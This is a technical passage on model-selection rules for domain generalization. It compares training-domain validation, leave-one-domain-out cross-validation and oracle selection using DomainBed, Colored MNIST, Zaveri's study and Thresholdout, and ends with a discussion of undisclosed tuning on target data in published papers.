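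Under this assumption the sample size is the number of domains, which is usually tiny. With 20 candidates and 10,000 held-out pictures, Hoeffding's inequality put every score within 1.8 points of its true value at 95% confidence. For 20 finished candidates scored on three new domains, the same formula gives a margin of 106 points, which guarantees nothing. A margin of 10 points would take more than 330 domains, and more pictures from the same three cameras would not increase the sample size.

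That is a worst-case bound, and a developer only needs the differences between candidates to be accurate. Suppose one setting beats another by 2 points on average over all possible camera sites, and the difference varies from site to site with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the variation is roughly normal, the worse setting will have the higher average about 19% of the time with three sites and 0.3% of the time with thirty. The rule selects for average performance across sites, but a team adding a fourth camera needs the setting that works best at that one site. Even if the team knew the true average difference, the setting that is better on average would do worse at 31% of individual new sites.

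Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, aim for an acceptable error rate on almost every domain, which is stricter than a low average error. They point out that an average error of 25% can mean perfect results on three quarters of the domains and 100% error on the rest. They assume that some available classifier does acceptably everywhere, and ask how many domains a learner must sample to find one. The answer depends on the size of the largest set of domains for which, however the set is divided in two, some classifier does well on every domain in one part and badly on every domain in the other. This size is 1 if the domains are all similar, and can be large if they differ a great deal and the classifiers are flexible. Their theory concerns learning a classifier from scratch, which is harder than choosing among twenty settings, but it explains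 why no fixed number of domains is enough for every problem.

Another weakness is that the inner models train on one domain fewer than the final model. With three cameras, each inner model trains on pictures from two, and the best learning rate or amount of regularization for two cameras may not be the best for three. With only two training domains, as in Colored MNIST, each inner model trains on just one. Adding domains reduces this mismatch but requires more fits. *OoD-Bench* (2021), a benchmark that measures different types of shift, dropped the rule partly because of the mismatch and partly because of the computation required when there are many domains.

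Some versions of the rule try to avoid settings that fail badly on one domain by rewarding a high minimum or penalizing variation between domains. Both make the score more sensitive to noise. If the score is half the mean and half the minimum of three accuracies, the weakest domain gets two thirds of the weight. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean can even lower the score when accuracy improves. For example, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% give a score of 71.8, but raising the first to 95% lowers it to 71.4.

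### Rotated targets and reserved domains

Many papers instead use the name "leave-one-domain-out" for the benchmark practice of making each domain the target in turn and averaging the results. This practice evaluates a method but doesn't specify how to choose its hyperparameters. *DSP-Reg* (2026), for example, describes its protocol as leave-one-domain-out cross-validation but tunes on validation data split off from the training domains. The name can also obscure the use of target data. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) reports that in several earlier papers "leave-one-domain-out validation" meant tuning hyperparameters after looking at data from the unseen domain.

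A variant of the rule that takes less computation reserves one domain, or one fixed set of domains, for validation and never trains on it. Each candidate is then trained only once, and the developer can score finished models, including those trained with different seeds. However, training loses the reserved data, and the results depend on which domain the developer reserved. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey that calls this procedure leave-one-domain-out validation, warns that this dependence may make the results unstable.

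Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared validation on a reserved domain with validation on the training domains, using medical data. To predict deaths in intensive care, they trained on patients from three regions of the United States, reserved patients whose hospital had no recorded region for validation, and tested on patients from the South. The other tasks used chest X-rays, with two American collections for training, a third for validation, and one from outside the United States as the target. They tried ERM and seven specialised methods, drew ten hyperparameter settings for each, and repeated the search five times. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

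ERM did slightly worse with the reserved domain on all three tasks:

| Task | Training-domain validation | Reserved domain |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| Eight diagnoses from X-rays | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia from X-rays | 0.718 | 0.697 |

Across all eight methods, the reserved domain gave the lower score in 19 of 24 comparisons. Most of the differences were smaller than the spread between repetitions. The intensive-care target may also not have involved much of a shift, since ERM did as well there as a model trained on the South itself.

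Validation on the reserved domain worked much better than training-domain validation when Zhang and colleagues added a shortcut to the intensive-care data, a copy of the label with some values flipped. In the most extreme version, they flipped between 0% and 20% of the values in the training regions, 50% in the reserved domain and 90% in the target. ERM scored 0.305 with training-domain validation, far worse than guessing, and 0.678 with the reserved domain. When the feature was close to useless in the training regions, both validation methods gave 0.865.

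Zhang and colleagues say this advantage was expected, because they designed the reserved domain to lie between the training domains and the target. A developer who knows which available domain is most like the target has good reason to reserve it. There is no sign in Zhang and colleagues' unmodified data that reserving an arbitrary hospital helps.

### DomainBed's results under the rule

In the DomainBed preprint, ERM averaged 63.8% accuracy on the target domains under leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and 67.0% under training-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that training-domain validation did better across multiple datasets and algorithms, but did not claim that it was the right way to tune. The per-dataset results show how much the average depends on one dataset. The last row of the table below is recomputed from the others.

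| Dataset | Training-domain validation, preprint | Leave-one-domain-out, preprint | Training-domain validation, published | Leave-one-domain-out, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 51.5 | 36.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 41.4 |
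| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 69.5 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 67.6 |

Colored MNIST, where the inner models train on a single domain, accounts for about four fifths of the gap in the preprint. Excluding it reduces the gap from 3.2 points to 0.8. In the published version, excluding Colored MNIST reduces the gap from 3.4 points to 1.5, and more than half of the remaining gap comes from Terra Incognita, where ERM's averages have standard errors of 1.4 and 1.8 points.

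The remaining gap is small but fairly consistent. Excluding Colored MNIST, the preprint has 54 algorithm-dataset pairs. Leave-one-domain-out gave lower accuracy in 38 of them, higher in 8 and the same in 8. On PACS it was worse for all nine algorithms. The three training domains in PACS look very different from one another, so removing one takes away a whole style, and the domain left out may be a poor guide to the target.

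### The opposite result with linear classifiers

Li and colleagues found that leave-one-domain-out cross-validation did better than training-domain validation on several of the same datasets. They extracted image features with fixed networks and trained only a linear support vector machine on those features. A single hyperparameter, $C$, set the balance between fitting the data and keeping the classifier simple. They could try many closely spaced values of $C$ because each fit was fast and had no random starting point.

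| Dataset | Leave-one-domain-out | Training-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Office-Home | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 97.2 | 95.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 |

These accuracies are for the larger of two feature networks. The pattern was the same with the smaller one, and across all the comparisons the rule was never worse by more than 0.2 points.

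Li and colleagues explain the gains through a bound on the error on new domains. Like the usual bounds for new examples, it adds a term for the model's flexibility to the training error. But it has an extra flexibility term that shrinks only as the number of domains grows, so the best model for unseen domains should be simpler than the best one for familiar domains. Their experiments were consistent with this: on Terra Incognita, the average $\log C$ was 5.37 with training-domain validation, which means very little regularization, and −0.17 with leave-one-domain-out validation.

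Li and colleagues consider their result decisive and attribute DomainBed's opposite finding to noisy tuning, which they say used too few trials and repetitions for neural networks. The claim about too few trials is doubtful, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that running more than 20 did not significantly improve their results, though noise from training itself may still matter. The experiment with linear classifiers shows that the rule can find the right amount of regularization when that is the only choice and the scores are stable, but neither condition holds when fine-tuning a whole network.

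### Zaveri's study

Zaveri's paper of November 2026 is the most careful test of whether scores on left-out domains lead to better hyperparameter choices. Its first experiment used PACS and 8,000 product reviews from four categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products). Zaveri compared training-domain validation with the half-mean, half-minimum score described above. He paired each with two search methods, random search and particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of trial settings towards the best found so far. For each target, he ran each search ten times, trying 100 settings per run. He measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

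The new score gave lower average target accuracy in all four comparisons. With particle swarm optimization, the difference was −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). Poor optimization of the new score doesn't explain the result, because the swarm found settings with higher scores than random search did. Nor does a lack of computation, since every setting took three inner fits instead of one. When Zaveri reduced the weight of the minimum afterwards, accuracy rose by 0.31 points on PACS, mostly because of the sketches, and fell by 0.41 points on the reviews.

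He then gave every rule the same pool of 64 settings so that the search would not affect the comparison. He measured the target accuracy of all 64 settings on each of the eight targets in VLCS and Office-Home, and used the results to design a new rule.

| Score used for selection | Rank correlation with target accuracy, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Mean regret over the eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
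| Training-domain validation | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 points |
| Leave-one-domain-out average | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.06 points |
| The same average minus the standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.16 points |

Over the two datasets, the correlations were similar, at 0.87 for training-domain validation and 0.82 for the leave-one-domain-out average, but the average's regret was more than twice as high. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average lowered the correlation to 0.75 but nearly halved the regret.

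Zaveri's new rule kept the 16 settings with the best training-domain validation scores, then chose the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out average minus the standard deviation. He fixed the rule before training or testing anything on Terra Incognita, which has four target domains, or SVIRO, which has synthetic images of the interiors of ten car models. He compared the rule with training-domain validation on the same pool of settings and trained each chosen setting with five seeds.

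The new rule gained 0.444 points on Terra Incognita and lost 0.251 on SVIRO. The average effect, with the two datasets weighted equally, was +0.097 points (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960). The rule did better on five targets and worse on nine. Its selection took 7,584 fits in total, including the 2,688 needed for training-domain validation alone.

Each dataset's average depends heavily on a single target. The largest gain was 2.7 points, at one camera location in Terra Incognita, and the largest loss was 4.3 points, on one car model in SVIRO. Without these two targets, the effect would be negative on Terra Incognita and positive on SVIRO. The overall effect is +0.10 when the two datasets are weighted equally, but −0.05 when all 14 targets are weighted equally. For 11 of the 14 targets, the sign of the difference also changed between training seeds.

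In all 14 cases, the new rule chose a setting with a better leave-one-domain-out score than training-domain validation's choice, but only five of those settings did better on the target. Settings that training-domain validation ranked second to eighth did better five times and worse three times, while those ranked ninth to sixteenth did worse all six times. Zaveri noticed this pattern only afterwards, so a rule with a shorter list would need a new test. He tried shortlists of two, four and eight on all four datasets, and each did worse on average than training-domain validation. All nine alternatives he compared, including the original rule, lost to training-domain validation on more targets than they won.

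This doesn't prove that the two ways of choosing are equally good. To show equivalence, a researcher would set a margin in advance, say half a point, and find that the whole interval falls inside it. Zaveri set no margin, and his interval extends beyond half a point in both directions. The data don't rule out a gain of 0.9 points, which would matter to many users.

The study doesn't show that leaving out domains fails in general. The confirmation tested only one rule, which first discarded three quarters of the settings by training-domain validation and also penalized variation. Zaveri compared the plain average with training-domain validation only on the eight targets he used for development. All the later experiments used one pretrained network, with most of its layers frozen and only 200 training updates. Such short training may not produce much of the overfitting to familiar domains that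 the rule is good at detecting. That could be why Li and colleagues saw gains on Terra Incognita and SVIRO that Zaveri did not, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### When the rule should win

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation ranks candidates differently from training-domain validation only if training on a domain raises some candidates' accuracy there more than others'. Suppose a network identifies animals in pictures from several cameras. With weak regularization, it learns the background at each camera and correctly classifies 93% of new pictures from the cameras it trained on, but only 60% from a camera left out. With strong regularization, it relies more on the animal, and the figures are 88% and 75%. Training-domain validation therefore selects weak regularization, while leave-one-domain-out selects strong.

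However, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation does not detect the lighting shortcut described earlier. The shortcut works at all three old cameras, so a classifier that learned it at two of them does well at the third but still fails at the fourth.

The rule should do best when there are many training domains and they differ from each other in the same ways as the target will differ from them. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, offers some support: its baseline models did at least as well on the target when selected on reserved domains as when selected on held-out data from the training domains. *WILDS* notes that this contradicts DomainBed's finding and suggests one possible reason, which is that its own datasets tend to have many more domains, while DomainBed's are few and can be as different as cartoons and photos. It also mentions differences in procedure,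 so the number of domains may not be the whole explanation.

Even with many domains, however, performance on the reserved ones may not predict test performance. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found only a weak correlation between performance on the reserved cameras and on the test cameras in the benchmark's camera-trap dataset. They warn that this could make it hard to develop models for that dataset.

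The number of domains also affects which version is practical. Li and colleagues recommend cross-validation when there are few domains and a single reserved set when there are many. A team with thirty cameras could reserve six and still train each candidate once on the other twenty-four. A team with three cameras would have to train every inner model on two and judge each setting by three scores. The results from DomainBed and Zaveri give the smaller team little reason to train the extra models unless its candidates differ mainly in how closely they fit the training data.

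## Selection on the target domain

Oracle selection, the third of DomainBed's rules, chooses the model with the highest accuracy on labelled pictures from the target domain. The team with three cameras would have to label pictures from the fourth camera before installing it. But the rule needs no assumption about how the old sites relate to the new one, because the validation pictures come from the same distribution as the pictures the model will later receive. The bound for ordinary validation therefore applies again, and more pictures bring the choice closer to the best candidate.

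### A reference for the candidate pool

When a selected model does badly on the target domain, either the pool contained no good candidate or the selection rule missed one. The first case requires a better training method and the second a better selection rule, but telling the two cases apart requires target labels. An oracle result estimates the target accuracy of the best candidate in the pool. Subtracting the target accuracy of another rule's choice from the oracle accuracy gives an estimate of that rule's regret.

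Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle selection for methods that come without a selection rule. Such a method may still be worth developing, and an oracle result shows whether its search produces anything useful. They ask researchers to label oracle results, compare them only with baselines tuned in the same way, and state how they limited access to the target domain, since without a limit a researcher could train on the target data. WOODS, a benchmark for time series, follows this practice. It lists oracle results separately from training-domain validation results, allows one query per hyperparameter choice, and acknowledges that the oracle breaks the assumption of an unseen target.

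Other papers have used the oracle without saying so.

### Twenty queries at the final checkpoint

DomainBed limits oracle selection to 20 queries for each algorithm and target domain, one per hyperparameter combination and only at the final checkpoint. It selects the model on one set of target images and reports accuracy on another, so a high validation score due to chance does not inflate the reported accuracy.

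The table compares ERM's target accuracy under training-domain validation and under the oracle, in both versions of the paper.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation, preprint | Oracle, preprint | Difference | Training-domain validation, published | Oracle, published | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 58.5 | +6.5 | 51.5 | 57.8 | +6.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.1 | +0.1 | 98.0 | 97.8 | −0.2 |
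| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.8 | +0.4 | 77.5 | 77.6 | +0.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.1 | +1.4 | 85.5 | 86.7 | +1.2 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.1 | −0.4 | 66.5 | 66.4 | −0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 52.7 | +5.5 | 46.1 | 53.0 | +6.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 41.6 | +0.4 | 40.9 | 41.3 | +0.4 |
| Average | 67.0 | 68.9 | +1.9 | 66.6 | 68.7 | +2.1 |

Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita account for almost all of the average difference. On the other five datasets, the oracle gains about 0.4 points in the preprint and 0.3 in the published version. Either training-domain validation already selects a candidate close to the best on those five, or the limited oracle also misses better candidates.

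On Terra Incognita, the gain also depends on the camera. In the preprint, it is 9.1 points at location 100, about 6 at locations 38 and 46, and only 1.0 at location 43. A developer with one new site could therefore lose a lot or almost nothing without target labels.

Oracle selection can do worse than training-domain validation, as it does on Office-Home, because the two rules choose from different pools. In Facebook's selection code, training-domain validation chooses the checkpoint as well as the hyperparameters, while the oracle considers only the last checkpoint of each run. In an example configuration from the preprint, a run lasts 2,500 updates and reports its accuracy every 300. Training-domain validation would then choose among roughly 180 candidates and the oracle among 20. If a run peaks early and then gets worse on the target, the oracle cannot select its best checkpoint.

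Sampling error also contributes. An Office-Home domain has about 3,900 pictures on average, which leaves about 780 for the oracle's choice. An accuracy of 67% measured on 780 pictures has a standard error of 1.7 points, more than enough to misrank candidates of similar quality. Training-domain validation can use three times as many pictures because it has three domains. The loss on Office-Home is small, and most of it comes from the art domain, where the two results are 62.7% and 61.2% with standard errors above one point.

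Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore warn that oracle results can be too high or too low. They overestimate the performance someone without target labels can expect, because the model was chosen using those labels. They may also underestimate the performance of the best model the method could produce, because the query limit excludes other checkpoints and hyperparameters.

A larger search on PACS shows how much the second problem can matter. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 combinations for ERM instead of 20:

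| Selection rule | 20 combinations | 100 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Oracle | 86.7 | 88.0 |

The oracle selected better models from the larger pool, but training-domain validation did not, so the gap between the two rules grew from 1.2 points to 2.8. Some growth is expected from the larger pool alone. If target accuracies in a pool follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 models is on average 3.7 points above the mean, and the best of 100 is 5.0 points above it. An oracle result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the search, and a method that gets more trials than its baseline has an unfair advantage.

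Limiting the number of labelled target examples would be closer to what a user with a small labelling budget could do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried this but gave it up because the results varied too much. Small samples make comparisons between classifiers noisy. For example, if one of two classifiers is right and the other wrong on 30% of the pictures, the difference between their accuracies measured on 100 labelled pictures has a standard error of about 5.5 points, as large as the oracle's advantage on Terra Incognita. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error falls to 1.7 points.

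### Colored MNIST by hand

Colored MNIST is simple enough that we can predict what each selection rule will choose. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) describe how to build it in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*. Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so a classifier that recognizes every digit is right 75% of the time. Each image then gets one of two colours, which agrees with the resulting label with a probability $a$ that depends on the domain. In DomainBed's three domains, $a$ is 90%, 80% and 10%.

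A classifier can use the shape of the digit, the colour, or both. They conflict only when one points to the wrong label. Colour is right and shape wrong with probability $0.25a$, and shape is right and colour wrong with probability $0.75(1-a)$. Following colour is the better policy if

$$0.25\,a>0.75\,(1-a),\quad\text{that is, if } a>0.75.$$

By the same reasoning, a classifier does best by reading the colours in reverse if $a$ is below 0.25. Between those values, it does best by following shape. For several training domains of equal size, the same thresholds apply to the average of their $a$ values.

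When the 10% domain is the target, the training domains have $a=0.9$ and $a=0.8$, which average 0.85, so a network that fits them well learns colour. The colour classifier scores 85% in training-domain validation and the shape classifier scores 75%. No classifier that uses these two features can beat 85%, so the rule will select colour however many candidates the developer trains. On the target, colour is right 10% of the time and shape 75%, so the regret is 65 points.

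Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation also selects hyperparameters that lead to colour. An inner model that learns colour scores 90% when trained on the 80% domain and tested on the 90% domain, and 80% when the domains are swapped. The average is again 85%, compared with 75% for hyperparameters that lead to shape. Subtracting the standard deviation, as some of the rules Zaveri tested do, lowers colour's score only to 80%.

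**The 90% domain as target.** The training domains have $a=0.8$ and $a=0.1$, which average 0.45. When the two are pooled, colour is nearly useless for prediction, so a network trained on both learns shape. It scores 75% on both the training-domain validation data and the target.

Leave-one-domain-out fails here because each inner model is trained on only one domain. The one trained on the 80% domain learns colour and scores 10% on the 10% domain. The one trained on the 10% domain learns colour in reverse and scores 20% on the 80% domain. Hyperparameters that train a network well therefore average 15%, although they would produce a good shape classifier if the network were trained on both domains. A network that learns nothing scores 50% on each domain by guessing, so leave-one-domain-out selects the hyperparameters that produced it, and the final model also guesses.

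With the 80% domain as target, the hyperparameters that train well average only 10%, and the rule again prefers guessing.

DomainBed's results for ERM agree closely with these predictions:

| Target domain | Training-domain validation: predicted | Preprint | Published | Leave-one-domain-out: predicted | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 50 | 46.0 | 50.0 |
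| 80% | 75 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 50 | 46.6 | 50.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Average | 53.3 | 52.0 | 51.5 | 36.7 | 34.2 | 36.7 |

The guessing models were probably checkpoints from very early in training, which leave-one-domain-out can choose but the oracle cannot. If a final checkpoint had still been guessing with the 10% domain as target, it would have scored about 50% there and the oracle would have chosen it, but the oracle's choice for ERM scored 30.0% in the preprint and 28.7% in the published version.

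Leave-one-domain-out therefore has low averages on this dataset because there are only two training domains, and in two of the three cases colour and label are linked in opposite directions in those two domains. These averages are weak evidence of how the rule would perform with twenty hospitals as training domains.

### IRM and ERM under the three rules

The choice of selection rule also affects the comparison between IRM and ERM most on Colored MNIST. When the 10% domain is the target, an optimal classifier based on colour would be 90% confident in one training domain and 80% confident in the other, so colour doesn't meet IRM's condition that the same classifier be optimal in every training domain. Shape does, because the optimal confidence is 75% in both. A large enough penalty should therefore make IRM rely less on colour, while a small one leaves it close to ERM.

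| Selection rule | ERM, preprint | IRM, preprint | ERM, published | IRM, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

Under training-domain validation, the two methods perform about equally. IRM leads slightly under leave-one-domain-out validation, but the lead is within the noise, since IRM's published average has a standard error of 4.2 points. Under oracle selection, IRM leads by 11.7 points in the preprint and 9.9 in the published version.

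IRM's entire lead over ERM in the preprint comes from the 10% domain, where the models picked by oracle selection score 65.2% for IRM and 30.0% for ERM. On the other two domains, the methods are within half a point of each other. IRM's search therefore produced models that rely mostly on shape, but training-domain validation rejected them because predicting from colour scores higher on the training domains. The model selected instead scored 10.1% on the target.

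These results also show why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz insist on tuning baselines the same way as new methods. A paper that compared IRM under oracle selection with ERM under training-domain validation would report a gain of 18.2 points. Using oracle selection for ERM as well would reduce that gain by 6.5 points.

Whether IRM works on Colored MNIST depends on how the model is selected. IRM can train a much better model than ERM, but a developer needs some way to recognize that model. A few target labels would be enough, because on 20 labelled images from the 10% domain, a colour classifier would get about 2 right and IRM's better model about 13. A developer without target labels would need a rule based on IRM's assumption, such as preferring candidates that do equally well in both training domains. A shape classifier would pass that test with 75% accuracy in each domain, but random guessing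 would also pass with 50% in each, so the rule would also have to require a minimum accuracy.

On the 10% domain, IRM, the best-known method, does no better than guessing under the two DomainBed rules that use no target labels. Under the third rule, the oracle, it scores 58.5% in the published version, and VREx, a related method that penalizes differences in loss between training domains, scores 55.2%. Wang and colleagues wrongly write that IRM does no better than guessing under all three rules.

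Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of training domains. They prove that, in the worst case, any learning algorithm needs a number of domains at least proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible error, even with unlimited data from each domain. They also trained models on versions of Colored MNIST with many domains, randomly choosing the link between colour and label in each, and tested them on a domain where colour carried no information about the label. With training-domain validation, ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with 4 domains to 71.4% with 6 and 74.4% with 192, close to the ceiling of 75%. IRM's accuracy started at 55.0% and reached 72.9%.

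The rule for $a$ explains part of this improvement. If the domains' values of $a$ are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a network learns colour, or colour in reverse, only when their average is above 0.75 or below 0.25. The chance of that is 25% with two domains, 8% with four and 3% with six. The variety of the domains also matters, because a network trained on a hundred domains with values between 0.8 and 0.9 would still learn colour and still score well in training-domain validation.

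### What the oracle does for the other methods

Oracle selection favours specialised methods on Colored MNIST, but DomainBed's averages over all seven datasets don't support that as a general rule. Under the oracle, the best specialised method beats ERM by only 0.5 points in both versions of the paper. That method is MMD in the preprint (69.4% to 68.9%) and CORAL in the published version (69.2% to 68.7%).

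IRM's average in the preprint is 0.3 points above ERM's under the oracle and 1.0 below it under training-domain validation. IRM leads under the oracle only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, its average under the oracle is 1.8 points below ERM's.

Most methods benefit from target labels. Across the preprint's 63 algorithm-dataset pairs, oracle selection gave higher accuracy than training-domain validation in 47, lower in 9 and the same in 7. It was better for all nine algorithms on Colored MNIST, PACS and Terra Incognita. It raises ERM's average accuracy by about 2 points, roughly four times the best specialised method's lead over ERM when both are selected this way. A method tuned on the target can therefore appear to beat an ERM baseline tuned on the training domains even if it is no better.

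### Several target domains at once

Yu and colleagues measured the oracle's advantage on two larger datasets and tested a way to reduce it. A researcher who tunes for one target domain can pick hyperparameters that happen to suit that domain. If one model has to serve several target domains, its hyperparameters must be a compromise between them.

They used two datasets, DomainNet and NICO++. NICO++ has 88,866 photographs in 60 classes, and its six domains differ in background or conditions, such as grass, water or dim light. They split each dataset's six domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. For the ordinary result, they took the test accuracy of the hyperparameters with the best validation accuracy on the training domains. For the oracle, they took the highest test accuracy of any hyperparameters in the search. They called the difference between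 the two accuracies "leakage".

They then restricted the oracle to one set of hyperparameters shared across two or three target domains. For two domains, they averaged the results over all possible pairs. The table gives the oracle's advantage in percentage points.

| Target domains | Ordinary accuracy | Advantage with one target | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 39.94 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
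| DomainNet: clipart, infographics, paintings | 41.64 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 74.28 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 76.71 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

When hyperparameters are chosen jointly for three targets instead of one, the advantage shrinks by 35% to 79%. On the quick drawings, the joint choice did worse than ordinary selection (10.81% against 11.09%) because the hyperparameters that raised the average over the three domains did not suit the drawings.

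If the oracle maximizes average accuracy, its advantage cannot grow when it has to serve more targets. For $K$ target domains with accuracies $A_1,\dots,A_K$,

$$\max_c\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k(c)\ \le\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_c A_k(c).$$

The left side is the best that a single candidate can do, and the right side allows a different candidate for each domain. They are equal only if one candidate is best on every domain. The experiment's contribution is therefore the size of the reduction, which depends on how much the best hyperparameters differ between target domains.

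DomainBed used separate images for selecting models and reporting accuracy. Yu and colleagues chose the highest test accuracy and reported that same number, so with one target, their measured advantage from selecting on the target could not be negative and includes some luck. Both studies still find a small advantage on DomainNet.

Testing on several domains reduces the benefit of tuning on the target but doesn't make it harmless, because even the reduced advantages of 0.53 and 0.72 points are as large as the best specialised method's lead over ERM in DomainBed. It also leaves fewer domains for training. If three domains in a six-domain dataset serve as targets, only three remain. Yu and colleagues chose to use two targets at a time for their ranking of ten methods under their revised protocol.

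### The reusable holdout

DomainBed's query limit works partly because the researcher draws all 20 combinations at random before seeing any target results. The usual validation bound holds for $K$ candidates fixed in advance. It no longer holds if the researcher changes the search after seeing the first 20 scores and queries the target data again, because the new candidates depend on the same target images. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) studies queries that may depend on earlier answers. The paper treats it as crucial that a safeguard still hold after repeated queries and cover whatever the researcher later does with the answers.

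Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest the reusable holdout of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) as an alternative to the query limit. This method adds random noise to an accuracy before reporting it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives the algorithm, called Thresholdout, which takes a training set, a holdout set of $n$ examples, a threshold $T$, a noise rate $\sigma$ and a budget $B$.

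When the researcher asks for a model's accuracy, Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two values differ by less than the threshold plus some noise, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with noise from a Laplace distribution of scale $\sigma$ and deducts one from the budget. Once the budget reaches zero, it returns no more values. A researcher can therefore make a very large number of queries, as long as few of them produce a difference above the noisy threshold.

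The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that no single example has much influence on the answers. Replacing one holdout example changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most

$$e^{2B/(\sigma n)}.$$

With 1,000 holdout pictures, a budget of 20 and $\sigma=0.02$, the exponent is 2 and the factor is 7.4, which is a weak guarantee. With 10,000 pictures the factor falls to 1.2. The noise in each answer has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, or 2.8 percentage points here, which is larger than many differences between candidates. Reducing the factor to 1.2 with 1,000 pictures would require ten times as much noise.

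*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* also proves a version of the guarantee that allows a small slack $\delta$. Its exponent, $\sqrt{32B\ln(2/\delta)}/(\sigma n)$, grows with the square root of the budget. For $\delta=0.01$, this version is tighter for budgets above about 42.

Thresholdout is much less useful when the holdout comes from a new domain. It draws on its budget only when accuracy on the training and holdout sets differs by more than a threshold, which in its original setting means that the model has overfitted the training data. Under a domain shift, the two accuracies may differ by tens of points for nearly every candidate. Almost every query would then use up part of the budget, and Thresholdout would do little more than limit the number of queries and add noise to the answers. A threshold high enough to avoid this would hide the differences that Thresholdout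 is supposed to detect.

The two kinds of limit stop a researcher from fitting the particular pictures in the holdout, so that the reported accuracy holds for new pictures from the same domain, but the researcher can still learn which candidate suits that domain. Choosing one of 20 candidates conveys at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information about the target labels. On the 10% domain of Colored MNIST, that was enough to raise IRM's accuracy from 10.1% to 65.2%, and noise of 2.8 points would hardly have affected the choice.

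## Undisclosed tuning on target data in published work

In many papers, researchers used target labels to choose their models without disclosing it, which makes the reported accuracies look like what a developer could expect on an unseen domain. This can happen without bad intent, because public benchmarks usually include labels for every domain, and a researcher who sees the target accuracy after each run will find it hard to ignore.

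### How target data gets into a result

Suppose the team with three old cameras is writing a paper and already has labelled pictures from the fourth. It could pick the learning rate or checkpoint that does best on those pictures. It could also use early results from the fourth camera to decide which learning rates to search, then run a search that follows DomainBed's rules exactly. If the paper treats each camera as the target in turn, the team could set different hyperparameter values for each one. If the team knows that the fourth camera takes mostly night pictures, it could design a method that does well at night.

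| Use of target data | What the paper may reveal | What the code may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Picking hyperparameters | The selection rule, if the paper states one | The final values, and the rule if the authors release the search script |
| Picking the checkpoint | Often nothing | A line that saves the model whenever target accuracy improves |
| Narrowing the search range beforehand | The range, but not the reason for it | The same |
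| Setting values for each target domain | A list of values | Separate configuration files, but not how the authors chose the values |
| Designing the method around the split | The idea itself, to a reader who knows how the dataset was built | Use of the variable that defined the split |

Checkpoint selection on target data is the easiest to detect, because the training script has to contain the comparison between checkpoints. A narrowed search range is almost impossible to detect. Yu and colleagues lowered the range for one setting of MMD because the training loss would not fall otherwise, a legitimate reason that needs no target data. The published range would have been identical if they had lowered it after looking at target accuracy. Separate values for each target domain can also be legitimate. DomainBed selects separately for each target, and a list of final values doesn't show whether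 the scores used to select them came from the training domains.

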